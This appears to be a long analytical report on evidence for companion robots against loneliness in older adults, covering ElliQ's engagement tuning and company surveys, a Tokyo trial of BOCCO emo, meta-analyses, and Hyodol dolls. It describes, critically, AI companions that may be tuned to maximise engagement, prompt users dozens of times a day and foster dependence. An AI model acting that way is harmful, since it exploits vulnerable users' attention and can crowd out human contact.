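The company first tuned such settings in 2018 and 2019, when about 200 people aged 62 to 97 in California and Florida tried the robot at home. It collected usage patterns, interviewed users and, with their consent, recorded interactions in some homes with an extra camera. Broadbent and colleagues report that the results let the company "calibrate" how often ElliQ speaks up, what kind of approach it makes and which features it puts first. The company did not publish these results academically, and Broadbent and colleagues don't mention how it judged which settings were better. If the company picked the frequency that produced the most use, it was pursuing engagement even if no individual robot learned to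 do so. Choosing the frequency at which people stopped complaining would be closer to pursuing comfort.

The company has kept tuning ElliQ since then, with software updates every three or four weeks. In 2020 Skuler spoke of needing A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions. ElliQ has also changed a great deal. *Negotiating independence* (Oitzman and Demaitre, 2026) describes a "relationship orchestrator" that draws on several large language models. According to Intuition Robotics' *Building responsible AI*, separate components now plan, generate responses and carry out actions. A language model that ends each reply with a friendly question can lengthen a conversation even if the planning component has no instruction to prolong it, so an account of the planner alone no longer covers everything that affects use.

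The company's idea of trust raises a similar problem. Broadbent and colleagues write that "trust" between a user and ElliQ can be classified by the frequency, variety, consistency and conversational depth of their interactions. All four describe how a person uses the robot, and frequency is the most direct measure of engagement. A man could rely on ElliQ completely for his pills and still score low on variety and depth because he uses it for nothing else. A woman who asks the same anxious question twenty times every evening would score high on frequency and consistency. Oitzman and Demaitre describe trust as a central metric of the system. Nobody outside the company knows whether the classification affects how often the robot speaks, but if it does, ElliQ may most often approach the people who already use it heavily.

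### From 8 interactions a day to 45

Reported use has risen more than fivefold in six years.

| Date of the figures | Daily use | Users and source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 8 interactions, at least 2 of them started by ElliQ | Test users, mostly aged 80 to 90; Demaitre |
| 2023 | About 30 uses, on several days a week | New York's programme; Broadbent and colleagues |
| September 2025 | No total; ElliQ starts about 60% of interactions | Skuler's estimate; Wessling |
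| January 2026 | 45 "touch points" | Skuler's figure; Oitzman and Demaitre |

The 2020 figures are the most informative because they include time. Users spent only six minutes a day, or 45 seconds per interaction, in "pure interaction", which excludes music and other content. The later figures don't include time, so they can't show whether people now talk to ElliQ for much longer or just exchange more short remarks with it.

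If the two most recent figures can be combined, ElliQ begins 60% of 45 daily interactions, or roughly 27, and the user begins the other 18. In 2020 the robot began at least two a day and the user at most six, so users would now be starting at least three times as many as before, while the robot may be starting up to 13 times as many. Over 15 waking hours, 27 would be about one every half hour. Yet Broadbent and colleagues described a robot that prompts its users "several times a day", and even then some of them were surprised or annoyed. Either ElliQ now prompts users much more often, or most of the 27 are not spoken prompts.

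The second explanation is plausible, because the company may have changed what it counts. A "touch point" could be a light or an on-screen message that nobody responded to. With a language model, a ten-minute chat could count as one interaction or as twenty turns. The averages may cover every day or only days when someone used the robot, which would matter for New York, where people used it on "multiple days a week". The users also differ. The company recruited its early testers directly or through homecare agencies, whereas New York's users came through a public programme. People who gave the robot back probably drop out of later averages, which would raise the average even if nobody used ElliQ more.

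Even a consistent count would mix users' requests with their replies to the robot, which are different kinds of evidence. A woman who asks ElliQ for a song wants something from it, but she may only be polite when it asks how she is and she answers "fine". A company can raise the number of replies by having the robot speak more often. Skuler compared the 45 touch points with the monthly phone calls that good health care providers make, but a nurse who calls once a month and listens for ten minutes may learn more than a robot does from 45 short exchanges.

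### Consent, reminders and a limit on overtures

One of Intuition Robotics' safeguards on engagement is that ElliQ needs the user's consent before it takes up a goal, even if a doctor or relative recommended it. If a daughter wants her mother to walk every day, the robot can propose this, but the mother has to agree. Skuler calls this a process of negotiation. Requiring consent protects people from having a programme imposed on them, and it gives the robot's interruptions a purpose that the user has chosen.

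A user can agree to a goal without agreeing to how often the robot interrupts them to promote it. A woman who says yes to more exercise may expect one reminder a day and get five. She may also say yes because refusing seems rude, or because her daughter is sitting next to her.

ElliQ also keeps reminding people that it is an AI. Skuler told Wessling that the company deliberately does the opposite of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human, and that it avoided a human name and shape for the same reason. New York's law on AI companions also requires such reminders. The reminders address part of Sparrow's objection to robot pets, since ElliQ doesn't encourage a false belief about what it is. They do less to prevent dependence, because a person can know what a machine is and still be distressed without it. Many testers who had ElliQ for at least six months considered it a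 friend, and Skuler has said that users place it somewhere between a therapist and a spouse.

The most direct limit is in the company's code of ethics, last updated in May 2026. To prevent over-reliance, ElliQ is supposed to create opportunities for contact with other people and to limit its own overtures each day. The company also promises never to exploit the relationship to sell users more products. The code gives no number for the daily limit, so outsiders can't check whether the robot keeps to it. If ElliQ really starts 27 interactions a day, the limit is at least that high, or some of those interactions don't count as overtures.

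The limit also covers only interactions the robot starts, so a lonely man who wakes ElliQ forty times a night would not reach it. Under the code, the user's benefit comes first and the user's wishes guide all interactions. These principles agree for most people on most days, but the code does not specify what should happen when they conflict, as when someone wants to spend every evening with the robot and has stopped answering the phone.

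Most of the company's technical safeguards address dangers other than overuse. Oitzman and Demaitre describe three layers: the filters built into commercial language models, the company's own layer for intercepting medical advice and signs of a mental health crisis, and hard-coded rules that keep ElliQ supportive and open about being an AI. These layers check what the robot says, so they could allow an excessive amount of conversation in a day as long as it was kind and accurate.

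### A survey conducted by the robot

The best-known evidence that ElliQ reduces loneliness is a survey of its users. They came from 15 programmes in the United States and Canada, run by organisations such as New York's Office for the Aging, family medicine clinics, visiting nurse services and Meals on Wheels. Of the 278 users approached, 173 answered. Broadbent and colleagues report that 80% of those who answered said they were less lonely in the robot's company. They also report that 74% said their quality of life had become better or very much better since they got it, and 56% agreed that it helped them connect to other people.

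On average, the respondents had registered more than nine months earlier and had used ElliQ for about seven months, so novelty probably doesn't explain their answers. They also answered the survey at home rather than in a laboratory, and the 62% response rate is respectable for a customer survey.

About 138 of the 173 respondents felt less lonely with the robot there, but the other 105 users did not respond. If none of those 105 felt less lonely, the share of all users who did is 138 out of 278, or about 50%. If all of them did, it is 243 out of 278, or about 87%. The same calculation for connecting to other people gives a range of 35% to 73%.

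The true figure is probably below the 80% that the company can advertise, because respondents had used the robot on more days than non-respondents, and people who like a robot tend to use it more. The survey also left out anyone who gave ElliQ up within the first 30 days, so even the bounds apply only to people who kept it for a month. Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and recommend following up with people who did not respond.

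The questionnaire, the Companion Robot Impact Scale (CoBot-I-7), has more serious weaknesses. Its seven short items cover loneliness, health, cognition, mood and quality of life. The company chose it because other questionnaires seemed too complex for its users, a fair concern with people in their eighties and nineties. The company also had ElliQ ask the questions.

Having ElliQ give the survey makes it cheap to run and easy to answer, but the response rate then depends on engagement. Someone who has stopped listening to the robot will probably ignore its survey too. People who do answer are telling the robot directly whether it has been good company, and many will be kinder than they would be on paper. Participants in these programmes did not pay for ElliQ, so some may also have worried that they would lose the robot if they rated it poorly. A postal form or a call from someone outside the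 company would avoid much of this, though fewer people might reply.

The loneliness item is also ambiguous, because users who say they feel less lonely when the robot is there are comparing those times with times when it is not. A woman whose evenings have become easier since ElliQ arrived would agree with the item, but so would a woman who is as lonely as ever in its company and much lonelier whenever it breaks down. Strong agreement could therefore be a sign of either relief or dependence. It would be better to ask users about their loneliness in general, before and after the robot arrives, and to ask separately about distress without it.

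The item on connecting with people is also hard to interpret. Broadbent and colleagues describe it as asking about connection "to other people", but Demaitre's interview about the survey, *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship* (2024), describes a question about connecting with the outside world, which the news or one of ElliQ's virtual museum tours might provide. Demaitre takes the 56% as a sign that robots can help people engage with one another instead of replacing human contact, but nobody counted visits or phone calls. A user could have made one video call through the robot, agreed that it helped her connect, and still seen fewer people than the year before.

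Most importantly, everyone in the survey had an ElliQ, so there was no comparison group. People often accept such a device at a low point, after a death or a fall, and some of them would have felt better nine months later without it. The survey can't separate their recovery from the robot's effect. Demaitre reports that the study had "randomized controls", but Broadbent and colleagues describe neither random assignment nor a control group, and they call for randomised trials in future. Broadbent told Demaitre in the same interview that the next step would be a trial, "half with ElliQ and half with something else". The mistake may come from another experiment she mentioned, in which people randomly assigned to a robot followed instructions more often than people with a tablet.

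Broadbent also said that the company had primarily run the study. The company sold the robot, chose the questionnaire, had the robot administer it and helped write the paper, though none of this makes the answers false. Oitzman and Demaitre report even better results from the company's latest survey, in which 93% of users said ElliQ helps reduce their loneliness and 85% felt more connected to the outside world. They don't give the number of respondents or the response rate, so even rough bounds like those for the earlier survey can't be calculated.

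### New York's "95% reduction in loneliness"

The most widely repeated claim about ElliQ comes from New York's Office for the Aging, which reported a 95% reduction in loneliness. *Intuition Robotics brings generative AI capabilities to ElliQ 3* (Wessling, 2024) repeated the figure and attributed the reduction to the robot. Taken literally, the reduction would be astonishing, since someone who scored 60 on a loneliness scale from 0 to 100 would drop to 3.

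The 95% figure is the share of users who reported a reduction in loneliness, about 102 of the 107 people in the sample. The share would be the same if each of those 102 felt only slightly less lonely. To measure the size of the reduction, the office would have needed a loneliness score for each person from before the robot came.

All 107 respondents had kept ElliQ for at least 30 days, and there was no control group. Some had also taken part in the survey of 173, so the two results are not independent. The sample covered at most about a third of the New Yorkers who had received the robot by September 2023. The result shows that most people who kept ElliQ for a month and answered the questions were pleased with it. This is useful to an agency deciding whether older people will tolerate a talking robot at home, but much less useful for deciding whether the robot is worth more than another friendly-visitor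 scheme.

### Public money and missing trials

Public agencies have mostly not waited for stronger evidence. Washington's decision in March 2026 to cover ElliQ through Medicaid moved the robot from pilot schemes into ordinary public insurance. The case for acting early is that loneliness harms people now, many areas have too few volunteers to visit everyone, and a tabletop device carries less obvious risk than a drug. The case against is that once thousands of people rely on the robot, an agency will find it hard to withdraw it, even if a trial later shows little benefit.

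No randomised trial of ElliQ appears to have published results. Baycrest, a geriatric care and research centre in Toronto, registered one (NCT03972787), but its findings don't seem to be public, and Broadbent and colleagues cite none. The University of Texas Medical Branch was recruiting for a study of ElliQ in October 2026.

The findings of a future trial will depend heavily on what the control group receives. If they get a tablet with the same games and video calls, the trial will test whether a moving, lamp-shaped body adds anything. If they get a weekly call from a volunteer, the comparison will be closer to the choice a state agency faces. Neither comparison would isolate the effect of ElliQ starting conversations, the feature that sets it apart. To test that, the trial would have to give some participants an ElliQ that answers when spoken to but never speaks first, much as the Lovot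 trial compares an active robot with a quiet one. If the quiet version relieved loneliness equally well, the company could reduce the prompts without losing that benefit, although its interaction count would fall substantially.

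## The Tokyo trial of a talking robot for people living alone

ElliQ has no published randomised trial, but BOCCO emo, a talking robot made by the Japanese company Yukai Engineering, does. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports the trial, which took place in and around Tokyo. All the participants lived alone and felt lonely, so they are much more like the people who receive companion robots from agencies than care-home residents are. However, human operators wrote most of what BOCCO emo said in conversation.

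### Human replies in a robot's voice

If a woman told BOCCO emo that her knee hurt on the way back from the shops, the robot sent her voice message to an operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to speak aloud. The companies SECOM and DeNA ran this service day and night. The operators worked in shifts, so several people might answer her in a week. Her daughter could also type a message on a smartphone for the robot to read out.

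The robot automatically delivered quizzes, small tasks or messages about plants every morning and evening, and reminded people about medication, meals and appointments. Operators then replied to people's responses.

Murayama and Takase describe no learning algorithm. The closest thing to an engagement objective would be in the operators' guide, which the paper does not reproduce. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day with the robot, and half had about four or fewer. That is light use compared with the 45 daily "touch points" reported for ElliQ, though the two counts measure different things.

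The researchers recruited through flyers that invited older people to talk with a robot every day and did not stress loneliness. Participants had to be 65 or over, live alone, have no physical or cognitive impairment, and score at least 6 on a short loneliness scale that runs from 3 to 12. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the 73 people who qualified to four weeks with the robot and the other 37 to four weeks without it. The second group could have the robot afterward. Five people dropped out, leaving 34 in each group. The remaining 68 had an average age of 82, and 64 of them were women, so the trial provides very little evidence about men.

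### Three points on the loneliness scale

The main outcome was the score on the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale. Each item has four possible answers, from "never" to "always", and totals run from 20 to 80. The table gives each group's average change in score over the four weeks.

| Outcome and range | With robot | Without robot | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, 20–80 | −3.7 | −0.6 | −3.1 (−5.9 to −0.4) |
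| Psychological well-being, 0–25 | +2.1 | +0.1 | +1.9 (0.1 to 3.7) |
| Depressive symptoms, 0–24 | −2.0 | −0.7 | −1.3 (−3.3 to 0.7) |
| Frequency of laughter, 1–8 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 (−0.2 to 1.1) |
| Self-rated health, 1–4 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Confidence in managing one's health, 8–40 | +0.1 | +0.2 | 0.0 (−2.6 to 2.5) |
| Trust in other people, 1–7 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 (−0.4 to 0.6) |
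| Contacts with other people per month | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 (−7.6 to 7.8) |

A difference of 3.1 points is about the same as each person moving three of the twenty answers by one step, say from "sometimes" to "rarely". Starting scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the effect size is roughly 0.28. The interval runs from almost zero to about six points.

The researchers planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, which they took from the Auckland trial of Paro and considered meaningful. BOCCO emo's service probably eased loneliness over the month, but by less than that, since the whole interval lies below 7. The researchers suggest two reasons, which the trial did not test. Japanese people may hold back negative feelings, and care homes may amplify a robot's effect because residents have more company there.

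Well-being was the only one of the seven secondary outcomes to show a clear difference. If the robot had no effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one of the seven would still cross the usual significance threshold by chance about 30% of the time. The well-being result is consistent with the fall in loneliness, but it adds little evidence of its own.

Contact with relatives, friends and neighbours did not change. Participants had about 37 contacts a month at the start, more than one a day, so most were lonely without being isolated. The interval includes a loss or gain of nearly eight contacts a month, about a fifth of the total, and detecting a smaller loss would require a much larger trial. The questions covered meetings, phone calls, email and fax, so a grandchild's message through the robot may not have counted.

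Participants knew whether they had the robot. Staff from SECOM, which helped run the service, installed and collected the robots and handed out the questionnaires. People filled these in by themselves, which is better than answering the robot's own questions, as ElliQ's users did, but a month of friendly attention may still have made their answers more favorable. Staff gave out the last questionnaire when they collected the robot, so how participants felt even a week later is unknown.

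### What participants wrote

The researchers coded 42 comments from the robot group's open answers about the month: 17 on comfort and connection, 11 on mental stimulation, 9 on daily routine and 5 on contact with other people. A 77-year-old who had recently lost her husband found the daily conversations encouraging. An 84-year-old man liked the rhythm that regular greetings gave his day. An 89-year-old woman was happy to talk with her daughter and grandchildren through the robot, and another woman introduced it to her friends, who then had something new to talk about.

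Murayama and Takase conclude from comments like the last two that the robot led to more frequent social contact, but their count of contacts shows no rise. The robot may have made existing visits and calls livelier, which the count would not measure.

Only 26 of the 34 people said they were satisfied, but none of the four categories contains complaints. The comments therefore give a fair idea of what people enjoyed, but almost no idea of why the service disappointed the others.

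### A channel to people

A 90-year-old woman said that talking to a robot can feel mechanical, but that talking with BOCCO emo reassured her because it was like talking with a person. It seemed that way to her because a person was at the other end of the conversation.

Murayama and Takase acknowledge that the operators may have contributed to the effect, but think the findings probably extend to a wider range of robots because people who use fully automatic ones describe similar experiences. They have a point about some of the benefits. A reminder to take a pill works the same way whether a person or software wrote it, and a widow may like having something in the flat that says good morning. But people who describe two kinds of robot in similar terms may still get very different amounts of relief from them.

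The robot group gained a listening service that was open at three in the morning, while the control group gained nothing. The fall in loneliness could have come from the robot, the operators, the family messages or a combination. If the same operators had answered a telephone, loneliness might have fallen just as far. To find out, researchers would need to compare three groups, with operators on the phone, operators speaking through the robot, and a robot that composes its own replies.

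An operator can also notice that a woman sounds confused, or that she has mentioned nobody but the robot for a week. Nothing in the paper suggests that operators gained by keeping her talking, whereas an autonomous robot with an engagement objective would be rewarded for it and could run without a break. The Tokyo result is decent evidence for a human service delivered through a robot, but it gives no assurance about a machine that learns to prolong conversations. Companies have an obvious reason to replace round-the-clock operators with a language model, but the operators may have been the most important part of the service.

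### Do people with fewer contacts gain more?

The waiting group got the robot after the first month, so the researchers could later analyze both groups' time with it together. In *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, Murayama and Takase (2026) pooled data from 67 people and looked for traits associated with a larger fall in loneliness. Loneliness scores fell by 2.6 points on average, but individual changes ranged from an 18-point fall to a 13-point rise.

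The trial grouped participants by how often they had contact with others before the robot arrived: at least four times a week, one to three times, or less than once. Loneliness scores fell by an extra 2.14 points with each step towards less contact. People who began with above-median loneliness also improved by 2.52 points more than the rest. Sex, age, schooling, finances and health made no clear difference, though there were too few men for the comparison by sex to mean much.

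The evidence for the link with contact is too weak to justify an agency with 100 robots and 300 applicants starting with the people who see hardly anyone. A confidence interval from this kind of regression should be symmetrical around the estimate, but the published interval for contact, −4.31 to −0.04, is slightly lopsided. If the lower limit is correct, the upper one should be about +0.03, and the interval would include zero. The interval for initial loneliness has the same fault. At least one limit in each interval must be a misprint, and the p-values suggest it may be the lower one. Either way, both results are borderline in statistical significance.

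In the regression, the group that got the robot first improved by 3.16 points less than the group that waited. Yet the first group's loneliness fell by 3.7 points, and the average fall of 2.6 across everyone implies a fall of only about 1.5 in the second. The two randomised groups would have to differ greatly in other traits for the regression to reverse that order, and a mix-up in the group labels seems a simpler explanation. Murayama and Takase find the result difficult to explain and mention that the two groups used the robot at different times in the study.

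The people who waited had already become 0.6 points less lonely in their month without a robot. If the figure of 1.5 is right, the month with one reduced their loneliness by only about one point more.

Even with a clean table, before-and-after data cannot show who should get a robot, because they leave out how people would have changed without one. For example, isolated people might become 5 points less lonely with a robot and 4 points less lonely without one, perhaps because many of them joined soon after someone close to them died and were slowly recovering. Better-connected people might improve by 3 points with the robot and not at all without it. Loneliness would fall more among the isolated people, but the robot would account for only 1 point of their improvement, compared with 3 points for the better-connected people. An agency that chose the group with the larger fall would therefore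 give robots to the people who benefit less from them.

Murayama and Takase warn that regression to the mean may explain part of their finding on initial loneliness. People who score unusually high on one day tend to score closer to their average the next time, whatever happens in between. They call the whole analysis a source of hypotheses. A better test would compare the robot group with the control group separately at each level of contact. The randomised first month allows this, but with 34 people in each group and an average of eight or nine contacts a week, the least connected category is unlikely to have included more than a few people.

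### What the pooled studies add

The effect in the Tokyo trial is small compared with the pooled effect in *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025). This meta-analysis combined 42 effect sizes from 19 studies with 1,083 older adults, all published before the Tokyo trial. The pooled effect was −0.59 (interval −0.92 to −0.26), where a negative number means less loneliness. That would be a fall of six or seven points on the scale used in Tokyo.

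The 11 studies without control groups gave an estimate of −0.40, and the 8 with control groups gave −0.88. The table lists the interval for the controlled studies as −1.71 to 0.042, which includes zero and so contradicts the listed p-value of .042. The lower limit is 0.83 below the estimate, so the upper limit should be the same distance above it, at about −0.04. The printed figure has evidently lost its minus sign. The corrected interval just excludes zero, but it still ranges from a very large effect to one too small to notice.

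A few extreme results are a more likely cause of the larger figure than the one Mehrabi and Ghezelbash suggest, which is that more rigorous studies capture the effect better. A control group usually shrinks an estimate, because it subtracts the improvement that would have happened without the robot. In one of the eight controlled studies, haemodialysis patients in a Turkish hospital received robotic cats. That study supplied 4 of the 20 effect sizes, and its effects were far larger than those in people's own homes. Results vary so much across the controlled studies that the estimated standard deviation of their true effects is about 1, larger than the average effect.

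Effects were 0.39 standard deviations smaller in people's own homes than in nursing homes and similar facilities, which fits the modest result in Tokyo. Only one of the eight controlled studies took place in people's own homes, a Korean trial of cognitive exercises with a robot called PIO, so the average of −0.88 comes almost entirely from institutions. Some of the 19 studies tested Amazon's Alexa or an on-screen character rather than a robot.

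Small studies with favourable results were also over-represented, a common sign that disappointing ones went unpublished. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash reply that a lopsided pattern is natural, since a robot is unlikely to make anyone much lonelier. But small trials that found no effect may also go unpublished, and if many of those are missing, the true average effect is closer to zero.

In *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026) included only systems that talk without a human operator and only older people without cognitive impairment. Too few studies had usable control groups, so they pooled before-and-after changes from ten studies and found an effect of 0.35, where a positive number here means improvement. The four studies of physical robots gave 0.48, but with an interval from 0.02 to 0.94.

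To put Tokyo on the same footing takes a short calculation. Satake and colleagues divided each average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes, which depends on the spread of scores before ($s_1$) and after ($s_2$) and on the correlation $r$ between them:

$$s_{\text{change}} = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2 r s_1 s_2}$$

None of the studies reported $r$, so it was assumed to be 0.5. For the robot group in Tokyo, with standard deviations of 9.8 and 10.7, this gives an estimated standard deviation of 10.3 for individual changes, so a fall of 3.7 points is an effect of 0.36. That is almost exactly the average for autonomous systems, but it only weakly supports the idea that the operators were not essential, because both numbers include any improvement that would have happened anyway, and only Tokyo had a control group to measure it. The assumed $r$ also matters a good deal for a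 single study. The actual standard deviation of individual changes in Tokyo was 6.3, which would make the effect 0.59.

None of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed had blinded outcome assessment, and none used a validated measure of social isolation.

*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 60 older adults who lived alone spent two months with or without an AI care robot. Those with the robot improved on social isolation, loneliness and depression. The review also describes a study of Hyodol in which the drops in loneliness were too small to rule out chance.

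### Pepper in care homes

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) is useful because no operator spoke for its robot. Pepper, a humanoid about 1.2 metres tall, held conversations, played music, videos and games, and called relatives. Residents of eight care homes in England and one in Japan had six sessions with it over two weeks, each lasting up to three hours. For one group, the robot began with topics that suited the person's culture, such as football or the Second World War for an English resident, and used each answer to guess at other interests. A second group had a simpler version of the software, which started with less accurate guesses and did not apply what it learned to related topics. A third group received their usual care instead.

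Only 33 residents completed the trial. On a loneliness scale from 8 to 32, those with either robot improved by about 1 point and those without one got worse by 0.8, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. The difference was about 0.37 standard deviations, no smaller than in Tokyo, but the trial was far too small to confirm an effect of that size. It is better described as uninformative, though people sometimes cite it as evidence against robots.

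Emotional well-being did differ significantly between residents with a robot and those without. Most of the difference came from the ten people in usual care, whose average score fell from 83 to 68 out of 100, while the average with a robot rose from 79 to 82. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some residents may have been unhappy to see others get a robot when they did not. If so, their disappointment accounts for part of the apparent benefit. The groups also differed in schooling. Six of the ten people in usual care had primary education or less, compared with one of the twelve who had the full version of the software.

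### After the first few weeks

Disappointment in the control group and politeness in the robot group both make a robot look better. Blinding participants would prevent this, but people know whether they live with a talking robot. Researchers can still give the control group something equally attractive and have the questions asked by someone who does not know which group each participant was in.

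Novelty biases the estimate in the same direction. A new robot brings a visitor to install it, something to tell the neighbours about and a few weeks of discovery. By the fifth week, the working Paro no longer gave clearly more pleasure than a switched-off one, and the Tokyo trial lasted only four weeks. Its estimate covers the first month, so an agency cannot assume the effect would stay the same for a year. Some harms would also take longer to appear. A son is unlikely to stop visiting his mother within four weeks because she has a robot, but he might visit less often after a year.

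Most of the published trials are too short to show whether benefits last. The eight studies in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a 2026 meta-analysis, tested interventions lasting 2 to 12 weeks. *The impact of encouraging utterances* (Xiang and Kikuchi, 2026) describes a six-month study of Hyodol in which benefits appeared at three months but had disappeared by six. The paper's own experiment randomly assigned 18 older adults to weekly conversations with either a person or Sharp's small robot RoBoHoN. The Tokyo trial lacked this kind of comparison, but the experiment lasted six weeks, measured well-being rather than loneliness, and had too few participants to distinguish the effects of the two partners.

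*A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot*, from 2026, followed people for much longer but had no control group. It describes five women aged 85 to 90, with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis, who had a RoBoHoN at home. They enjoyed talking to it, and four wanted to keep it, but their scores on psychological scales did not consistently improve. Five cases are too few to establish whether the robot helped, though they show that someone can keep using and liking a robot for 18 months without consistent improvement on these scales.

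Two trial designs would fill some of these gaps. Chang and colleagues have registered a trial in Fuzhou, China, that compares a personalised robot with a standard one and with a control group given equal attention. They plan to follow up at three months. Tundra Space's *The Impact of Socially Supportive Robotic Intervention on Loneliness* names the robot as Lovot and gives April 2026 as the completion date. The other is the unpublished ElliQ trial in Baycrest's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, which enrolled 54 people aged 70 or over who lived alone. Half of them had the robot for eight weeks, gave it back, and answered the questions again after another eight weeks without it. This last round could show whether they ended up lonelier than before ElliQ arrived, which a trial that ended when the robot was collected would miss.

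## Attachment and dependence: Hyodol dolls and robots that were taken away

Public schemes run longer than most trials, so they leave more time to see whether people come to depend on a robot. One of the best known uses Hyodol, a soft talking doll that South Korean local governments give to older people living alone. Its makers gave it the character of a seven-year-old grandchild who wants looking after. Looking after it may comfort people who feel useless, but it also gives them something to worry about and eventually lose.

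The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) gives the company's count of about 14,500 dolls in use, including some in nursing homes. *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* (구, 2026), in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, reports only about 500 across 185 local governments. The lower figure is almost certainly a mistake, because *The Robotic Multi-Care Network* (2024), a field study, lists 575 dolls in the scheme's first three large distributions alone. One of those, in the Seoul district of Guro, supplied 225 dolls for 200 million won, or roughly 890,000 won each. Public welfare institutions have distributed over 90% of all Hyodols, so most users did not choose the doll in a shop.

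### What the doll says and reports

When a care worker installs a Hyodol, they enter the older person's birthday, religion, mealtimes, medication times and bedtime into an app. At the set times, the doll announces breakfast, reminds the person to take their pills and, as *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* describes, asks them to hold its hand afterwards. Half an hour before bedtime, it can play the Bible or Buddhist scripture. Pressing one ear starts songs, and pressing the other starts questions about the person's childhood.

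Older Hyodol dolls drew on thousands of recorded lines and could not hold a real conversation. Newer ones can converse using ChatGPT and also use scripts that Kim Ji-hee, the company's head, based on interviews with older people. None of the published descriptions mentions an algorithm that learns to prolong interaction. If Hyodol has an engagement objective, it is in the scripts and in how the company and care workers promote the doll.

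The doll also monitors its user. An infrared sensor in its neck detects movement, and the doll uploads data to a server every ten minutes. Care workers see a list of users marked green for active, red for possibly in trouble and grey for disconnected. Aju Daily reported in 2023 that the doll alerts a control centre after 24 hours without movement. If the user has consented, recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain also go to their welfare worker. South Korea recorded more than 3,920 "lonely deaths" in 2024, in which people died alone and lay undiscovered for some time, so local governments have a strong reason to want such alerts.

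Many red marks are false alarms, because the sensor stops working when the doll lies face down or under clothes. Someone then has to phone or visit. At least three people normally follow each user: the home-visit care worker, a manager at the welfare institution and someone at the company. A son or daughter can also follow the user through the app.

This monitoring gives care workers a good non-commercial reason to encourage use, since an unused doll can't detect a fall. It also makes the usage figures harder to interpret. A man may keep the doll beside him because he likes its company, or because he knows somebody will call if he stops using it. One man recorded a message on his doll saying he wanted to die that day. Care workers rushed to his home and found he was out feeding the pigeons. The social workers thought he had used the doll to reach them because he believed they were too busy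 to talk to him.

### A grandchild who waits at home

Kim told The Star that she made the doll dependent on its user because many older Koreans worked hard all their lives to support their families and feel empty once nobody needs them. The older men in Lisbon made a similar complaint. Hyodol therefore asks its user to pat its head, hold its hand and share snacks that it can't eat. During one of the field researchers' visits, a doll said it had had a nightmare, and its 84-year-old owner reassured it that she was there.

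One of the first lines Kim wrote greets users when they come home: "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day". The doll then asks to come along next time. Kim wanted this to be the warmest possible welcome, and many users like it. But a woman returning from an afternoon at a senior centre could also hear it as a reproach. Asking whom she met and what they talked about could sound just as welcoming without suggesting that she should have stayed in.

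*Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* (Lee, Yun and Park, 2024) found that people who saw the doll as a grandchild felt burdened and guilty when they couldn't play with it as it asked. Others were sorry that they had so little time for it because they were busy outside the home. *Dual impacts of anthropomorphic relationships with companion robots at home* (Yoon, Lee and Sohn, 2026) found that users in South Korea experienced emotional support and mental stimulation, but also excessive dependence, frustration and anxiety about mutual care. These findings come from interviews, so they show that such reactions occur but not how often.

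Care workers and company staff help build the attachment, alongside the doll's scripts. At a training session, a company instructor told welfare staff that users need up to three months to get used to the doll and urged them to keep encouraging people to accept it as a companion. Care workers suggest nicknames and clothes for it, and some institutions hold "adoption" ceremonies. On one visit, the instructor told a woman in her eighties that patting the doll might help prevent dementia, which gave her a medical reason to keep doing it. Many people need some help getting used to a talking doll, but care workers who spend three months encouraging someone to love one share responsibility for what happens when it is taken away.

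### Do heavier users do better?

The company reports that 73% of recipients kept interacting with the doll. Independent researchers have found lower rates for similar robots. In *Predicting Older Adults’ Characteristics Using SARs Through Conversational Interaction* (2025), 40.8% of 191 participants actively interacted with theirs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of interaction, and neither shows whether the people who interacted more felt better.

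The most direct test of whether more engagement brings more relief is a Hyodol study covered in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*. The researchers sorted users into three groups by how they engaged with the doll. They found no statistically significant fall in loneliness and no significant change in depression, so the study does not show that more engagement helps more.

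*Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (2026), the more favourable study in the same review, covered 60 people living alone in South Korea. The review does not name the robot. South Korean authorities hand out a robot from the company Wonderful Platform and dolls from another company, Mr. Mind, as well as Hyodol, so the improvements in the study can't be credited to Hyodol. A difference between having a robot and not having one also wouldn't show that an extra hour with it helps.

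A study by Lee and colleagues illustrates why heavy and light users are hard to compare. They gave Hyodols to 41 Korean American older adults in the north-eastern United States. Six returned theirs within a week, mostly because they were too busy for it. After four months, the other 35 could keep the doll for free or return it, and 24 kept it. Those who kept it rated their use of the doll and their satisfaction with it at 4.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.4 for the 11 who returned it.

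Depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, fell by 4.4 points among the keepers and 1.4 among the returners. That difference could be chance, because its 95% interval, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from 7.6 points in the keepers' favour to 1.6 in the returners' favour. It therefore doesn't prove that people who embrace the doll recover faster, though a company could present it that way. Loneliness, which was initially low in both groups, fell by 0.8 points among keepers and 0.3 among returners, and that difference could easily be chance too.

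Even a clear difference between keepers and returners would have been hard to attribute to the doll, because the groups already differed before they received it. Nine keepers and no returners had a diagnosis of depression, so the keepers had more room to improve, with or without a doll. Thirteen of the 24 keepers and none of the returners were in touch with their children twice a year or less. All eight men in the study were keepers.

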